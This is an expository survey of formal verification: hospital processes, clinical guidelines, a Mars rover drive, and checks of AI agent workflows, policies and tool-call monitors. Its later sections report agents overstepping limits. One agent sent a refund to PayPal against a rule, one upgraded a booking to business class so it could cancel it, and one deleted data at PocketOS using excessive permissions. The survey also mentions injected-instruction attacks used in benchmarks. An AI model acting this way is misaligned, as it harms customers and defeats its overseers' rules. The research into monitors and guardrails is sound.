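The clinicians first suggested that the nurse should draw a sample when the blood bank reports that the type is unknown. The checker confirmed that the blood would then always be prepared. But it also showed that the nurse might learn of the missing type only after finishing every other preparation and calling to ask for the blood, so the patient would have to wait for the test. As with the S3 bug at Amazon, the obvious fix wasn't good enough. In the next version, the nurse looks for the test result before ordering and draws a sample immediately if there is none. The checker verified that this removed both the deadlock and the late sample. Little-JIL has no good way to express time limits, so the proof covers only the order of events,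 not how long the patient waits.

A second liveness property, that the nurse eventually sees the transfusion order, failed in the roughly 10% of US hospitals where physicians then entered these orders on a computer. It failed because the nurse might never look at the task list, the only page that showed the order, which a busy nurse might open only at the start and end of a shift. A few large hospitals had changed their software to show an alert whenever someone opened the patient's record. When the team added this alert to the model, the property held, provided that the nurse used the computer at least once after the physician placed the order. That assumption is easier to accept than the one that the shop's manager will eventually answer, because so much nursing work involves the computer. However, hospitals with commercial software often couldn't get the alert added, so knowing the repair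 did not help them much.

Each of these checks took about 10 seconds or less on a laptop processor of the time. But the models usually covered one nurse giving one transfusion to one patient, so a mix-up between two patients could appear only indirectly, as a failed identity check. Chen and colleagues expected modelling many patients and staff to take much more time and memory.

### Mistakes in the models and the rules

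Most of the defects that model checking found in the Massachusetts project were in the models rather than in the hospitals. For example, when blood fails inspection, the nurse sends it back, gets a replacement and inspects that as well. In the Little-JIL model, the nurse signed the form without inspecting the replacement, because one setting was "continue" when it should have been "restart". Software engineers and medical experts had both inspected the definition carefully and missed the error.

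The mistake did no harm on the ward, because the hospital's own practice was correct and nurses didn't take their instructions from the model. The check was still valuable, because the researchers hoped that similar models might one day guide staff during treatment. An AI agent that followed this definition literally would have allowed a transfusion of blood that nobody had inspected.

The rules contained mistakes too. One required the nurse to check the patient's bracelet against the name and birth date the patient gives before starting the transfusion. The checker reported a violation in which the patient refuses consent, so there is no transfusion and no identity check. The clinicians had wanted to rule out any transfusion without a prior identity check, but the team had written a rule that also required an identity check in every run. The team changed the rule so that it applies only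 after the patient has signed the consent form.

The researchers found some problems before running any checks. When they tried to connect a rule to the steps it mentioned, they sometimes found that the model lacked a step or that one large step hid important details. They had to split "the right drug to the right patient at the right time" into several rules about particular names, dates and charts.

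### Chemotherapy and the fall in reported errors

The chemotherapy model was larger, with 467 steps. Almost half of them (207) dealt with 59 exceptional situations, such as a biopsy that does not show cancer.

One rule required the patient's record to contain the oncologist's consultation note before anyone administered the drugs. FLAVERS found a run that broke this rule. The oncologist may dictate the note days or weeks after seeing the patient, and a transcriber, sometimes outside the hospital, then types it and returns it for review. Meanwhile, other staff prepare and give the treatment. Avrunin and colleagues regard this as a real problem in the clinic, but they also say the note mainly serves billing and legal purposes and does not directly affect treatment. The violation may therefore not have endangered many patients.

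A deadlock in the same clinic was more dangerous. Before signing a treatment plan, a nurse needed the patient's height and weight to verify the doses. But a hospital rule required the scheduler to wait for the signed plan before booking the visit at which someone could verify those measurements. Some nurses got round this by signing plans they had not verified, and other staff could have taken the signature as confirmation that the doses were right. Chen and colleagues describe what seems to be the same deadlock and trace it to a change meant to spare ill patients an extra trip. The discovery led the clinic to change its process.

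According to Avrunin and colleagues, the team noticed this deadlock while writing the process down, because describing each person's work in detail showed that two people were waiting for each other. A model checker could easily have found it too. The checker was more useful for the transfusion, where it found a fault in the clinicians' own repair. Chen and colleagues think catching such faults may be the greatest direct benefit of verification. Hospitals tend to change their procedures a little at a time, often after an accident, and have few ways to tell whether a change solves one problem by creating another.

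The team also used the chemotherapy model to look for mistakes by the people involved. Model checking mostly explores the order of steps and assumes that staff carry out each one correctly. Fault tree analysis starts from a bad outcome and works backwards to the combinations of mistakes that could cause it. For "the patient is about to receive the wrong drugs", the program found two minimal combinations:

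- The oncologist writes the wrong orders, and neither the nurse nor the pharmacist who reviews them notices.
- The orders are correct, but the pharmacist prepares the wrong drugs.

Three people have to fail in the first case and only one in the second, which suggests adding a check after the drugs are prepared. The same analysis could be useful for a workflow in which a language model might get a step wrong.

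In 2010 Avrunin and colleagues wrote that they still had to find out whether their methods improved medical outcomes. *Understanding And Improving Chemotherapy Ordering And Delivery Using Process Elicitation And Validation*, a report on the chemotherapy study, offers some evidence. It states that error rates in the clinic's safety reporting system showed a statistically significant fall during and after the project (p < .001).

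This doesn't show that formal verification reduced the errors. A comparison over time can't separate the project's effects from those of other changes in the clinic, and a reporting system counts only the mistakes that staff report. The study also combined several methods. Researchers interviewed staff and wrote the process down, then validated the part concerned with treatment plans by analysing the definition, watching people work and interviewing them again. Validation revealed 82 omissions from the first description: 35 ordinary steps, 16 exceptional situations and 31 steps for dealing with them. Staff changed the process whenever either stage exposed a conflict or an ambiguity. The researchers credited the interviews and the discussions during validation with the reduction in errors, so writing the process down and comparing it with practice probably mattered more than any proof.

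In each of the two large studies, the team spent more than a month of effort, spread over a year or longer, describing the process, and about as much again on the rules. Some of this work was useful without further analysis. A senior pharmacist used an English version of the chemotherapy model, which the software generated automatically, in his daily work and to train junior colleagues.

### Clinical guidelines

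A hospital process coordinates several people, whereas a clinical guideline advises on how to treat a disease. Protocure, an EU-funded project, tested whether formal methods could find mistakes in such guidelines. *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2006) describes the project's two test cases, an American guideline on jaundice in newborn babies and a Dutch guideline for family doctors on type 2 diabetes. Both met high standards, and doctors in the Netherlands used the diabetes guideline every day.

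The researchers translated each text in two stages. They first wrote it in Asbru, a language for medical plans that can state a treatment's purpose, the conditions for starting or abandoning it, and its time limits. For example, intensive light therapy for jaundice aims to restore a normal level of bilirubin, the substance that causes the yellow colour, and the doctor must stop if the level has not fallen within four hours. The 10-page jaundice guideline became about 40 Asbru plans. The researchers then translated these plans into programs for KIV, a theorem prover, and proved some of the properties that the guideline should satisfy. They attempted only those that seemed feasible to prove.

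According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, Protocure measured its success by the number of errors it uncovered. Ten Teije and colleagues would have counted even several trivial errors as a success. That is a low bar, but a panel of medical experts judged the problems found to be serious. *Project objectives*, on the project's own website, is more cautious and reports that the panel considered a subset of the anomalies medically relevant. Careful authors and peer reviewers had missed these problems.

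As in Massachusetts, some of the benefit came from the translation, which exposes ambiguous sentences before anyone attempts a proof. Chen and colleagues also point out that the jaundice model covered only the normal procedure, whereas their transfusion model, with about 120 steps, included exceptions and several people working at once.

Protocure counted faults in documents. Better guidelines ought to lead to better treatment, but a doctor may already ignore a contradictory sentence, much as nurses worked around the missing blood type, so correcting it may not change treatment. The project's second phase moved the checks into the writing of new guidelines. This seems sensible because organizations revised most guidelines only every five years, so a mistake found after publication could stay in print for a long time.

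### An AI-planned drive on Mars

A command takes about twenty minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover or stop it in time. Engineers plan a drive, check it, transmit it and learn the result later. NASA says human planners have worked this way for 28 years. They study images and terrain data and mark a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. A bad route can end a rover's travels; for example, Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out.

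On 8 and 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover followed routes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had planned. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gave Claude orbital images and slope data, from which it identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples and laid out a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticized and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a notation made for Mars rovers. Before asking for a route, the engineers had supplied Claude with data and experience from years of driving.

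JPL then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, to check that they were compatible with the rover's flight software. NASA says this verified more than 500,000 variables. According to Anthropic, the simulation also projected the rover's positions along the route and looked for hazards.

Finally, engineers reviewed the plans. Anthropic reports that they made minor changes. In one place the route passed through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers split that part of the route into shorter segments. NASA does not say what the engineers changed, and describes the route as created without input from human route planners. The two accounts are compatible if NASA means only the first draft. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

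A simulation of this kind is not a proof, because it calculates only what would happen to a particular rover on a particular map, given certain assumptions about how the wheels grip. One run could track all 500,000 variables and still use only one value for the softness of the sand, while a proof would have to cover every softness within a stated range. Alibaba's Hoyan comes closer to a proof with its formulas for broken links.

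JPL could formally check some rules about the commands, such as that the rover must stow its arm before driving. This rule has the same form as "no payment before approval", and a program could check it over the whole command sequence without a model of Mars. Proving that the rover won't get stuck would be much harder, because it would require an accurate model of sand that nobody has touched. In the corridor, if the map had lacked the ripples, a proof based on it would not have accounted for them. The drivers caught them by looking at a different source of information.

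The rover's own navigation system also steers around obstacles between waypoints, though it can't detect them far ahead. The two successful drives therefore tested Claude's planning together with the simulation, the human review and the rover's navigation, and don't show how often Claude alone would have produced a safe route. According to Anthropic, which has an interest in the result, JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude could halve planning time.

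### Plants and cockpits

Power station operators follow written procedures, and Zhang (1999) applied the SPIN model checker to such procedures in *Model Checking Operator Procedures*. This kind of check requires a model of the plant as well as the procedure, because the plant can change between instructions.

Suppose the procedure for cleaning a filter is to close the inlet valve, drain the pipe, then remove the cover, and an automatic controller reopens the valve whenever the tank behind it gets too full. A model of the three steps alone would pass the check, but once the model includes the controller, the checker finds a run in which the valve opens while the cover is off. Unlike in the shop example, we can't assume that a step leaves everything else unchanged, because the equipment also acts by itself. Locking the valve before draining the pipe fixes the problem, and the checker can then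 confirm that no run lets liquid into the open filter.

A similar problem arises in aircraft when the autopilot is not doing what the pilot thinks it is doing. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) reviews attempts to find such mismatches. In a well-known example from a simulator study of the MD-88 airliner, a captain set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. Shortly before the aircraft reached that height, the autopilot switched by itself to the mode that levels the aircraft. The captain then adjusted the rate of climb, which cancelled this mode, and the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet.

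Rushby (2002) modelled this autopilot and a simplified version of a pilot's beliefs about it, then used a model checker to search for states in which the two differed. The search found the sequence that had surprised the captain. Like the small model of the DynamoDB outage, this one was built after the problem was known. It also assumes what the pilot believes, and another pilot may understand the autopilot better or worse.

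Safety standards encourage this kind of analysis mainly for software. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4 according to how much they must reduce risk. It recommends formal methods for the software at levels 2 and 3 and highly recommends them at level 4, where a developer who doesn't use them is expected to justify not doing so. A plant can follow these recommendations for its emergency shutdown software and still give its operators a procedure that nobody has formally checked.

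## What do checks of AI agents' fixed workflows find?

The Massachusetts researchers had to describe each hospital process by hand before they could check it. Developers of AI agents can often skip this work, because the software that runs the agent already contains a diagram of its steps. Programs that read this diagram have found dead ends, missing reviews and parallel steps that overwrite data. The best evidence comes from bugs in real projects, though it doesn't show how common such bugs are or how much harm they do.

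### What the graph fixes

LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, has developers list the steps of a workflow and the arrows between them. The shop could write its simplified refund workflow like this:

```python
g = StateGraph(Refund)
g.add_node("fraud_check", fraud_check)
g.add_node("ask_manager", ask_manager)
g.add_node("pay", pay)
g.add_node("refuse", refuse)

g.add_edge(START, "fraud_check")
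g.add_conditional_edges("fraud_check", route,
    {"clean": "ask_manager", "suspicious": "refuse"})
g.add_conditional_edges("ask_manager", decision,
    {"approved": "pay", "refused": "refuse"})
g.add_edge("pay", END)
g.add_edge("refuse", END)
app = g.compile()
```

Each `add_node` line names a step and the function that runs it, which may call a language model. `add_edge` draws an arrow that the workflow always follows. `add_conditional_edges` draws several arrows, and a function such as `route` picks one during the run. After the last line, the graph is complete, so a checker can read it without running any steps.

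This graph ensures that the workflow can reach `pay` only through `ask_manager`. It doesn't determine which arrow `route` picks, and if a language model makes that choice, it may choose wrongly. The graph also doesn't limit what happens inside a step. If the developer lets the language model in `fraud_check` use the payment service, the model can send money before the workflow reaches `ask_manager`.

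Other frameworks describe workflows less directly. In CrewAI, a developer lists tasks and says whether they run in sequence or under a manager. In AutoGen, the graph follows from the order in which agents take turns in a conversation. In Google's Agent Development Kit, a developer nests agents inside sequences, parallel groups and loops. Agentproof, the tool by Xavier and colleagues, has a translator for each of these frameworks. All the translators produce the same kind of graph, which labels each step as a tool, a language model, a human and so on. Describing their small email workflow by hand for the model checker SPIN takes about 60 lines.

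Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows*, compare such graphs with ordinary business processes. The designer of a business process normally fixes where each step can lead and when a loop ends. In an agent's workflow, a language model may decide when a loop ends, and it may also return the name of the next step, which may not match any step. Van der Aalst could reasonably assume that office workers won't repeat a loop forever, but a language model may continue the loop because it keeps finding fault with the same draft.

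A fixed limit on the number of rounds would solve this, but many developers don't seem to set one. *Loop Engineering* (2026) reports that Claude Code, an AI coding tool, found a spending or turn limit in 101 of 256 software repositories inspected for agent loops, and a goal or stop condition in 55. These counts are rough, because an AI tool made them and a developer may have set a limit outside the repository.

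### Six checks and the human gate

Agentproof checks six properties of the graph:

- The workflow can reach every exit from the start.
- From every step that it can reach, it can still get to an exit.
- Every step except an exit has an outgoing arrow.
- Every arrow leaving a router (a step that chooses between branches) carries a condition.
- Every tool step names its tools.
- At least one step involves a person.

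The first three checks find dead ends and loops with no exit. Chen and colleagues describe a research workflow in which the analysis step always led to verification and verification always led back to analysis. They say it cost $47,000 before anyone noticed. LangGraph compiles such a graph without reporting a problem, but a search backwards from the exit shows at once that neither step can reach it.

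The check for a person is a policy choice, since many harmless workflows don't need a person. It is also very weak. If the developer brings back the shortcut that pays refunds under €20 without anyone's approval, the workflow still passes because its graph contains the manager's approval step.

Agentproof has a stricter version for this. The developer lists the sensitive tools, and the program deletes every human step from the graph and searches it again from the start. If the search still reaches a sensitive tool, some path leads there without a human step. In the refund workflow, the program deletes `ask_manager` and finds that the shortcut still leads from `fraud_check` to `pay`, so the check fails. Without the shortcut, the search can reach only `refuse`, and the check succeeds.

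Even the stricter version doesn't establish that the person approved. If the developer accidentally connects the manager's refusal to `pay`, every path to `pay` still goes through the manager. To catch this mistake, the shop needs its rule "no payment before approval", with approval as a separate event.

All this depends on Agentproof correctly identifying which steps involve a person. In LangGraph, it looks for the word "human" in the step's name. It would therefore mistake `ask_manager` for a language-model step and report that nobody supervises the workflow. That false alarm would be a nuisance, but it would be more dangerous to mistake an automated step for human oversight. This would presumably happen with a step called `humanize_reply` that makes an email sound friendlier. Xavier and colleagues plan to have Agentproof look instead for the markers that make LangGraph pause.

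The researchers tried Agentproof on 18 workflows. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had agents brainstorming in an endless loop, one had a router with unconditional arrows, and one had a tool step without tools. Ten of the 18 had no human step. We can't infer from these figures how often developers make such mistakes, because the researchers wrote all the workflows themselves and planted defects in them. The figure of ten is especially hard to interpret because the researchers count one of the ten as a false alarm, and their precision of 75% for this check implies that only three were clear violations and the other six were arguable.

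They also generated ten random runs of each workflow and checked them against 15 rules, mostly about the order of steps. Searching the graphs found one violation that checking the runs had missed, an email draft that nobody reviewed. One would expect searching to find more violations than testing, but one case in 18 small workflows is little evidence of how many more.

The structural checks are fast enough for the 18 workflows, which had at most 12 steps each, since they took only about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps. The researchers acknowledge that a short script could perform any one of these checks. Extracting the graph correctly is harder, and they tested this on only 27 simplified examples.

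### Bugs from real projects

Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the public issue trackers of 13 agent frameworks. They classified 783 as workflow bugs, meaning that the fault was in how the workflow was put together and could be seen without running it. About a quarter of these bugs were visible in the shape of the workflow's graph, while the others depended on how a step or a piece of shared data behaves.

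For example, several steps may run in parallel and each write a summary to the same variable. In LangGraph, a developer can give the variable a merging rule that collects the summaries in a list. Without this rule, one summary overwrites another or the program stops with an error. The graph has the same arrows with or without the rule, so a check of its shape can't detect that the rule is missing. Chen and colleagues found this bug in an example that NVIDIA ships with its agent toolkit. The bug appears only when a batch is large enough for the steps to write at the same time, so a test with a small batch would miss it.

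The APSIS tool adds such details to the graph as labels and then searches for 12 kinds of mistake. One is that "two steps that can run at the same time write to a variable without a merging rule". If APSIS can't work out where an arrow leads, it assumes the worst case, which may cause false alarms.

They tested APSIS on 135 bugs, each with a faulty workflow and the version that the maintainers had repaired:

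| Method | Faulty versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks' own validators | 0% | 0% |
| CodeQL, extended to read the graphs | 17% | 6% |
| Three language models | 77–88% | 49–67% |
| APSIS | 84% | 8% |

The language models found about as many bugs as APSIS, but they also flagged about half or more of the repaired workflows. The frameworks' validators found none of the bugs, partly because of how the cases were chosen, since a mistake that the framework rejects immediately seldom becomes a bug report. When the researchers restricted APSIS to structural patterns, it found only 50% of the bugs. That gives a rough idea of how many a tool like Agentproof could find, though they didn't test Agentproof.

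APSIS's warnings were correct 91% of the time, but half the workflows in this test were faulty. If only one workflow in ten had a bug, the same detection rates would make about 54% of the warnings correct. Most developers would still find this acceptable, because a check takes less than a second and points to a particular step or variable.

The researchers then ran APSIS on workflows from more than 40 open-source projects and found 36 previously unreported bugs. The maintainers fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. This is better evidence than the 18 workflows written for Agentproof, because the maintainers agreed that the bugs were real. But the list contains only bugs that maintainers accepted, so it doesn't show how many other warnings were false. It also doesn't show how common such bugs are in agent software in general.

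Several of the 36 resemble mistakes that the shop could make:

- In SurfSense, a step that should have waited for two branches ran once for each, like the join that paid a refund twice.
- In OctoBot, runs shared a slot for an identifier, so a person's approval could resume the wrong run.
- In OpenAIWorkshop, the workflow returned its final revision without sending it to the reviewer.
- In CopilotKit, a loop ended only when a language model set a flag, and had no limit of its own.

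At least half of the 36 bugs involved shared data. In some cases, customers or users shared a memory that should have been separate. Judging by the short descriptions, most of the bugs would cause wrong results, crashes or wasted money, and few would directly cause something as drastic as deleting a database.

Chen and colleagues also present the PocketOS deletion as a workflow bug, because the agent had excessive permissions and no one had to confirm the command. That label seems a poor fit, since the coding agent chose its own steps and there was no fixed graph in which a checker could have detected the deletion in advance.

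### Checking what each step needs

A workflow can have a sensible graph and still fail because a step never gets the information it needs. *Lean4Agent* looks for such gaps in workflows whose steps have English instructions. It has three layers:

1. The structural layer checks that the arrows are valid and that no step reads a variable that no earlier step could have written.
2. The semantic layer gives each step preconditions and postconditions, and uses Lean to check that what comes before each step establishes its preconditions.
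3. The trajectory layer compares what the steps produced in an actual run with their postconditions, to find the step responsible for a failure.

Only the first two layers work before the run. In one example of a semantic error, a step searches a scientific paper and returns "snippets", each with a text and a source. The next step needs a summary and "passages" with page numbers. Both steps use the same variable, so the workflow passes the structural check, but the Lean check fails because the fields the second step needs are missing.

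A more subtle error occurs in a five-step workflow for repairing software. Each step starts a new conversation with the language model. The fourth step tells the model to verify "your fix", but the details of the fix are in an earlier conversation that the model can't see. A person reading the instructions in order would easily miss this error because they remember the earlier steps.

A language model also writes the preconditions and postconditions, based on the English instructions. The researchers checked 1,460 of these annotations by hand and found 36 mistakes, or about 2.5%. Correcting them didn't change whether any workflow passed. However, 34 of the 36 were too permissive, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake because it can let a faulty workflow pass.

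### The assumption about language models

Lean can't prove that a language model will follow an instruction, so the semantic layer assumes it. For every step *s* and every situation *e* before the step, it takes as an axiom (a statement accepted without proof) that

pre_s(*e*) ⇒ there is a situation *e*′ such that post_s(*e*, *e*′)

In words, if the step's preconditions hold, some outcome satisfies its postconditions. The researchers justify this by observing that language models usually do short tasks well. But the formula means only that a good outcome is possible. A proof that relies on it shows that the workflow works if every step goes right, but not how often that happens. If each of a workflow's ten steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time.

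The assumption is much more useful for finding bad workflows than for certifying good ones. If a step would lack information even when every earlier step had done its job, the design has a gap. But if the shop gives its fraud check the postcondition "the rating is correct", the proof rules out by assumption the error the shop is most worried about. The trajectory layer might detect a wrong rating later, but the customer would already have the money.

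### Do workflows that pass do better?

To test the semantic layer, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 generate and annotate 40 workflows. For each of two benchmarks they randomly chose three workflows that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five language models. One benchmark consisted of 50 difficult software bugs from SWE-Bench-Verified, and the other of 100 multiple-choice questions about AI papers from ELAIP-Bench. The table gives the average share of tasks solved:

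| Benchmark | Passing workflows | Failing workflows | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | 58.27% | 43.47% | 14.80 (10.00 to 19.60) |
| AI papers | 36.60% | 27.53% | 9.07 (5.66 to 13.07) |

With only three workflows in each group, one unusually bad workflow could account for much of a difference. The intervals come from paired resampling, which probably captures variation from the choice of tasks better than variation from the choice of workflows. But when the researchers repeated the test on AI papers, with workflows generated by GPT-5.4 and run by one language model, they found a similar difference of 11.67 points.

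These experiments measure task success, not safety. Nobody counted how often an agent deleted something or used a tool it shouldn't have, so a workflow that repairs more bugs might also do more damage. Workflows that passed the check still failed on about 42% of the software bugs and 63% of the questions.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the formal check. The passing workflows for software bugs typically had better retry loops and more precise variables, so they may simply have been better designed. Some of the rules encode the designers' opinions about good design, such as one that requires a workflow to judge each option in a multiple-choice question independently. Of 40 workflows for the AI papers, 21 failed the full check, but only 8 failed once the researchers removed the rules about the workflow as a whole. A person with a good checklist might have picked many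 of the same workflows without Lean.

A language model's review doesn't seem to be an adequate substitute for the Lean check, at least for software. GPT-5.5 gave scores of 2, 0 and 8 to the three software workflows that passed the Lean check, and 4, 5 and 8 to the three that failed. It agreed with Lean more closely on the AI papers. Six workflows per benchmark are too few to settle the question.

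A smaller experiment gives more direct evidence. In the workflow with five separate conversations, the researchers let the steps share one conversation instead, which repaired the gap Lean had found. GPT-5.2 then solved 62% of the software bugs instead of 52%, and GLM-5 solved 60% instead of 48%. In a workflow for the AI papers, the researchers passed on the reasons for each judgement as well as the judgement, and GLM-5 improved from 22% to 43%. Since the rest of each workflow apparently stayed the same, the workflows' general quality can't easily explain these gains. The defects Lean found evidently lowered performance, though a developer who had noticed them could have made the same repairs without a proof.

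The conditions can be too weak to be useful. In one run, an agent tried to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. The formal postcondition for the step that verified the fix required only that the evidence not be empty. The agent wrote some text, so Lean accepted the result, although two tests still failed. The trajectory layer caught the error because it also had the benchmark's test results. The shop wouldn't have such results when its agent writes "fraud check complete", so it should require a clean rating in the fraud service's own records.

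## Can a plan that an AI agent makes for itself be checked before it acts?

Suppose a customer writes to the shop that two of her five items arrived broken, that she paid partly with a gift card, and that she has since closed the bank account she used for the rest. The shop has no fixed workflow for this, so it lets its agent work out the steps. The agent's plan is new, so no earlier proof covers it. The right steps depend on what the agent finds when it looks up the order. If the gift-card service then reports an error, the agent has to change a plan it has already partly carried out.

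Researchers have tried checking the whole plan, a policy, or each action. Checking the whole plan can reveal that an early step will make a later one impossible, but the plan has to include a response to every result the agent might find. A policy is a small program that allows or blocks actions. The same policy applies to every customer, so it needs only one proof, but that proof covers the program and not what the agent does. Checking each action is a form of runtime monitoring, so it uses the real values, but it can't detect that an action will leave the agent unable to finish its task.

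### Translating a plan for a model checker

In the most direct method, a language model translates the agent's plan into states and arrows and the rules into temporal logic, and an ordinary model checker then checks the plan against the rules. Dantas and colleagues report that Ramani and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-5 on PlanBench, a collection of formal planning tasks. The method achieved an F1 score of 96.3% in determining whether plans obeyed their rules. The F1 score penalizes both false alarms and missed violations.

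This is a good score for a classifier, but it isn't a proof, because nobody has verified that the generated models mean the same as the plans.

Plan size is another limit. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, and none of the studies they reviewed shows model checking on tasks with hundreds of actions. VeriPlan, a tool that model-checks schedules written by a language model, improved the plans and users' satisfaction in a study with 12 people. But its plans are simple lists of steps, so they can't include a condition such as "refund the card if the account is still open, otherwise ask the customer", which the shop needs here.

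### Proving the policy instead

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, do most of the work before any customer arrives:

1. A language model reads a request such as "the agent can't send emails outside the company", along with a description of the agent. It writes a policy in Python, with preconditions and postconditions.
2. The system lists ambiguities in the request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible answers itself.
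3. A language model writes tests and revises the policy until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the policy meets its postconditions whenever its preconditions hold. If the proof fails, the language model revises the policy using the error report.

When the agent runs, software intercepts each action and checks whether the policy allows it. But a language model first has to extract the policy's inputs from the agent's text, and the proof doesn't cover this extraction. In an example from the system's prompt, the agent wants to email alex@example.com and someone identified only by name. The extraction in the example lists two addresses, and the second appears nowhere in the text. A policy about company addresses would then be applied to an address that the language model had made up.

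The researchers tested VeriGuard on Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents in four ways, for example by hiding instructions in the data they read. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, 51.9% of the attacks succeeded and the agents completed 42.1% of their tasks. With VeriGuard, no attacks succeeded and the agents completed 63.3% of their tasks. The attack success rate was also 0% with the other three language models tested.

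However, a much simpler guardrail, which gave a language model the same information and asked whether the action complied with the policy, also reduced successful attacks to 0% with all four. Agents with this guardrail completed fewer tasks (40.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash). Miculicich and colleagues conclude that strong language models can already detect such violations, and that stopping only the harmful part of an action is harder. When they added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack rate seems to have reached 0% before they added the formal proof. These results don't show whether the proof would help against attacks that the benchmark lacks.

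### Checking each tool call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each tool call before running it and doesn't require a plan. It checks the call against a record of the agent's earlier calls. For example, one rule allows the agent to read an order only if it has already looked up the customer successfully and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C turns the rules, the record and the proposed call into one formula, and blocks the call if an SMT solver finds that the formula can't be satisfied.

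Agent-C then tries to get a different call from the language model. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C can rewind the model to the start of the call and make it less likely to write the same thing again. With a commercial model, Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. After a fixed number of failures, it adds an error message listing the possible reasons, which the model can read before its next attempt.

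One test case closely resembles the shop's problem. A refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account, but a customer who paid by credit card insists on a PayPal refund. Although Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions, it tried to send the money to PayPal. With Agent-C, the model refused and passed the case to a person. However, the formal version of the rule, as printed, accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", so another rule or the refund service would have to check whose card it is.

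This case comes from τ-bench, a set of airline and retail tasks in which an agent deals with a simulated customer. Conformance, the share of cases in which the agent followed the rules, rose from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 100% scores are almost guaranteed by design, because the same rules are used to block calls and to measure conformance. Utility also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5 and from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude.

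Kamath and colleagues count a task towards utility only if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, call this measure the safe success rate. For *n* tasks it is

SSR = (1/*n*) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ)

where Rᵢ is 1 if task *i* ends with the right result and 0 otherwise, and Vᵢ is 1 if the agent broke a rule on the way and 0 otherwise. An agent that refunds the right sum without asking the manager gets no credit. The rise in utility therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 completed more tasks in total. Agent-C may have mostly turned forbidden completions into permitted ones, and the total could even have fallen. The shop would still be better off, since it wants refunds that are both correct and permitted.

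### Checking the plan and watching the agent

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines a check of the whole plan with a check of each action. A language model first drafts formal rules, contracts for the tools (preconditions and postconditions), and reusable sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling a booking. People then compare the rules with the written policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules. The researchers corrected some rules and added others while examining the results, so the first pass evidently missed some mistakes.

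For each request, Soteria works as follows:

1. The planner, a language model, writes a plan in a restricted language. The plan names the result of each tool call, for example `hrs` for the hours since booking, and later steps can branch on it.
2. Dafny, a program verifier, tries to prove that every call meets the tool's precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path obeys the rules.
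3. If a proof fails, the planner revises the plan, up to eight times. If it still fails, the agent goes ahead with the best partly verified plan.
4. A language model carries out the plan, which it sees as a shrinking checklist. It may depart from the checklist, but a monitor blocks any tool call that would break a rule. The agent can then look at the checklist for another way forward.

Branches let the plan cover results that the agent hasn't seen yet. Suppose an airline allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking and only if the passenger hasn't flown any part of the trip. The agent plans to look up the reservation, calculate the hours since booking, and cancel if the result is at most 24. The plan omits the check for flights already taken. The formal rule requires every cancellation to follow a check on the same reservation that found no such flights. Dafny finds a path that cancels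 without this check, so Soteria rejects the plan before any tool runs.

To show that a plan can't get stuck, Dafny has to prove at each branching step that

Σ ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ)

where Σ is everything known at that step and g₁ to gₙ are the conditions on its branches. In words, at least one branch always applies. This would catch the refund of exactly €100 that fitted neither branch of a sound workflow.

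The plan check has its own gaps. It rejects any plan with a loop. It also records that an amount came from a reservation lookup, but not which one, so an agent that looked up two reservations could apparently take the refund amount from the wrong one and still pass.

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, which involves long jobs with files and documents. They compared it with an agent without safeguards and with three existing systems. NeMo Guardrails has a language model judge each action, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check actions against formal rules. Each cell below gives Soteria's safe success rate, followed by the best rate among the four alternatives:

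| Language model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% / 50.0% | 35.1% / 20.2% | 11.6% / 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% / 36.0% | 45.6% / 38.6% | 16.3% / 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% / 30.0% | 56.1% / 31.6% | 9.3% / 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% / 56.0% | 90.4% / 46.5% | 18.6% / 11.6% |

Soteria broke none of the rules in these tests, while each alternative broke at least a few. The researchers scored the runs with the same rules that the monitor enforces, so these results, like Agent-C's, show that the monitor works but not that the rules are complete.

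One airline run shows why a safe success rate is needed. A customer asked an unguarded agent to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one to business class, apparently because the airline allows business-class passengers to cancel, and then cancelled both. The benchmark gave the run a full score because both reservations ended up cancelled.

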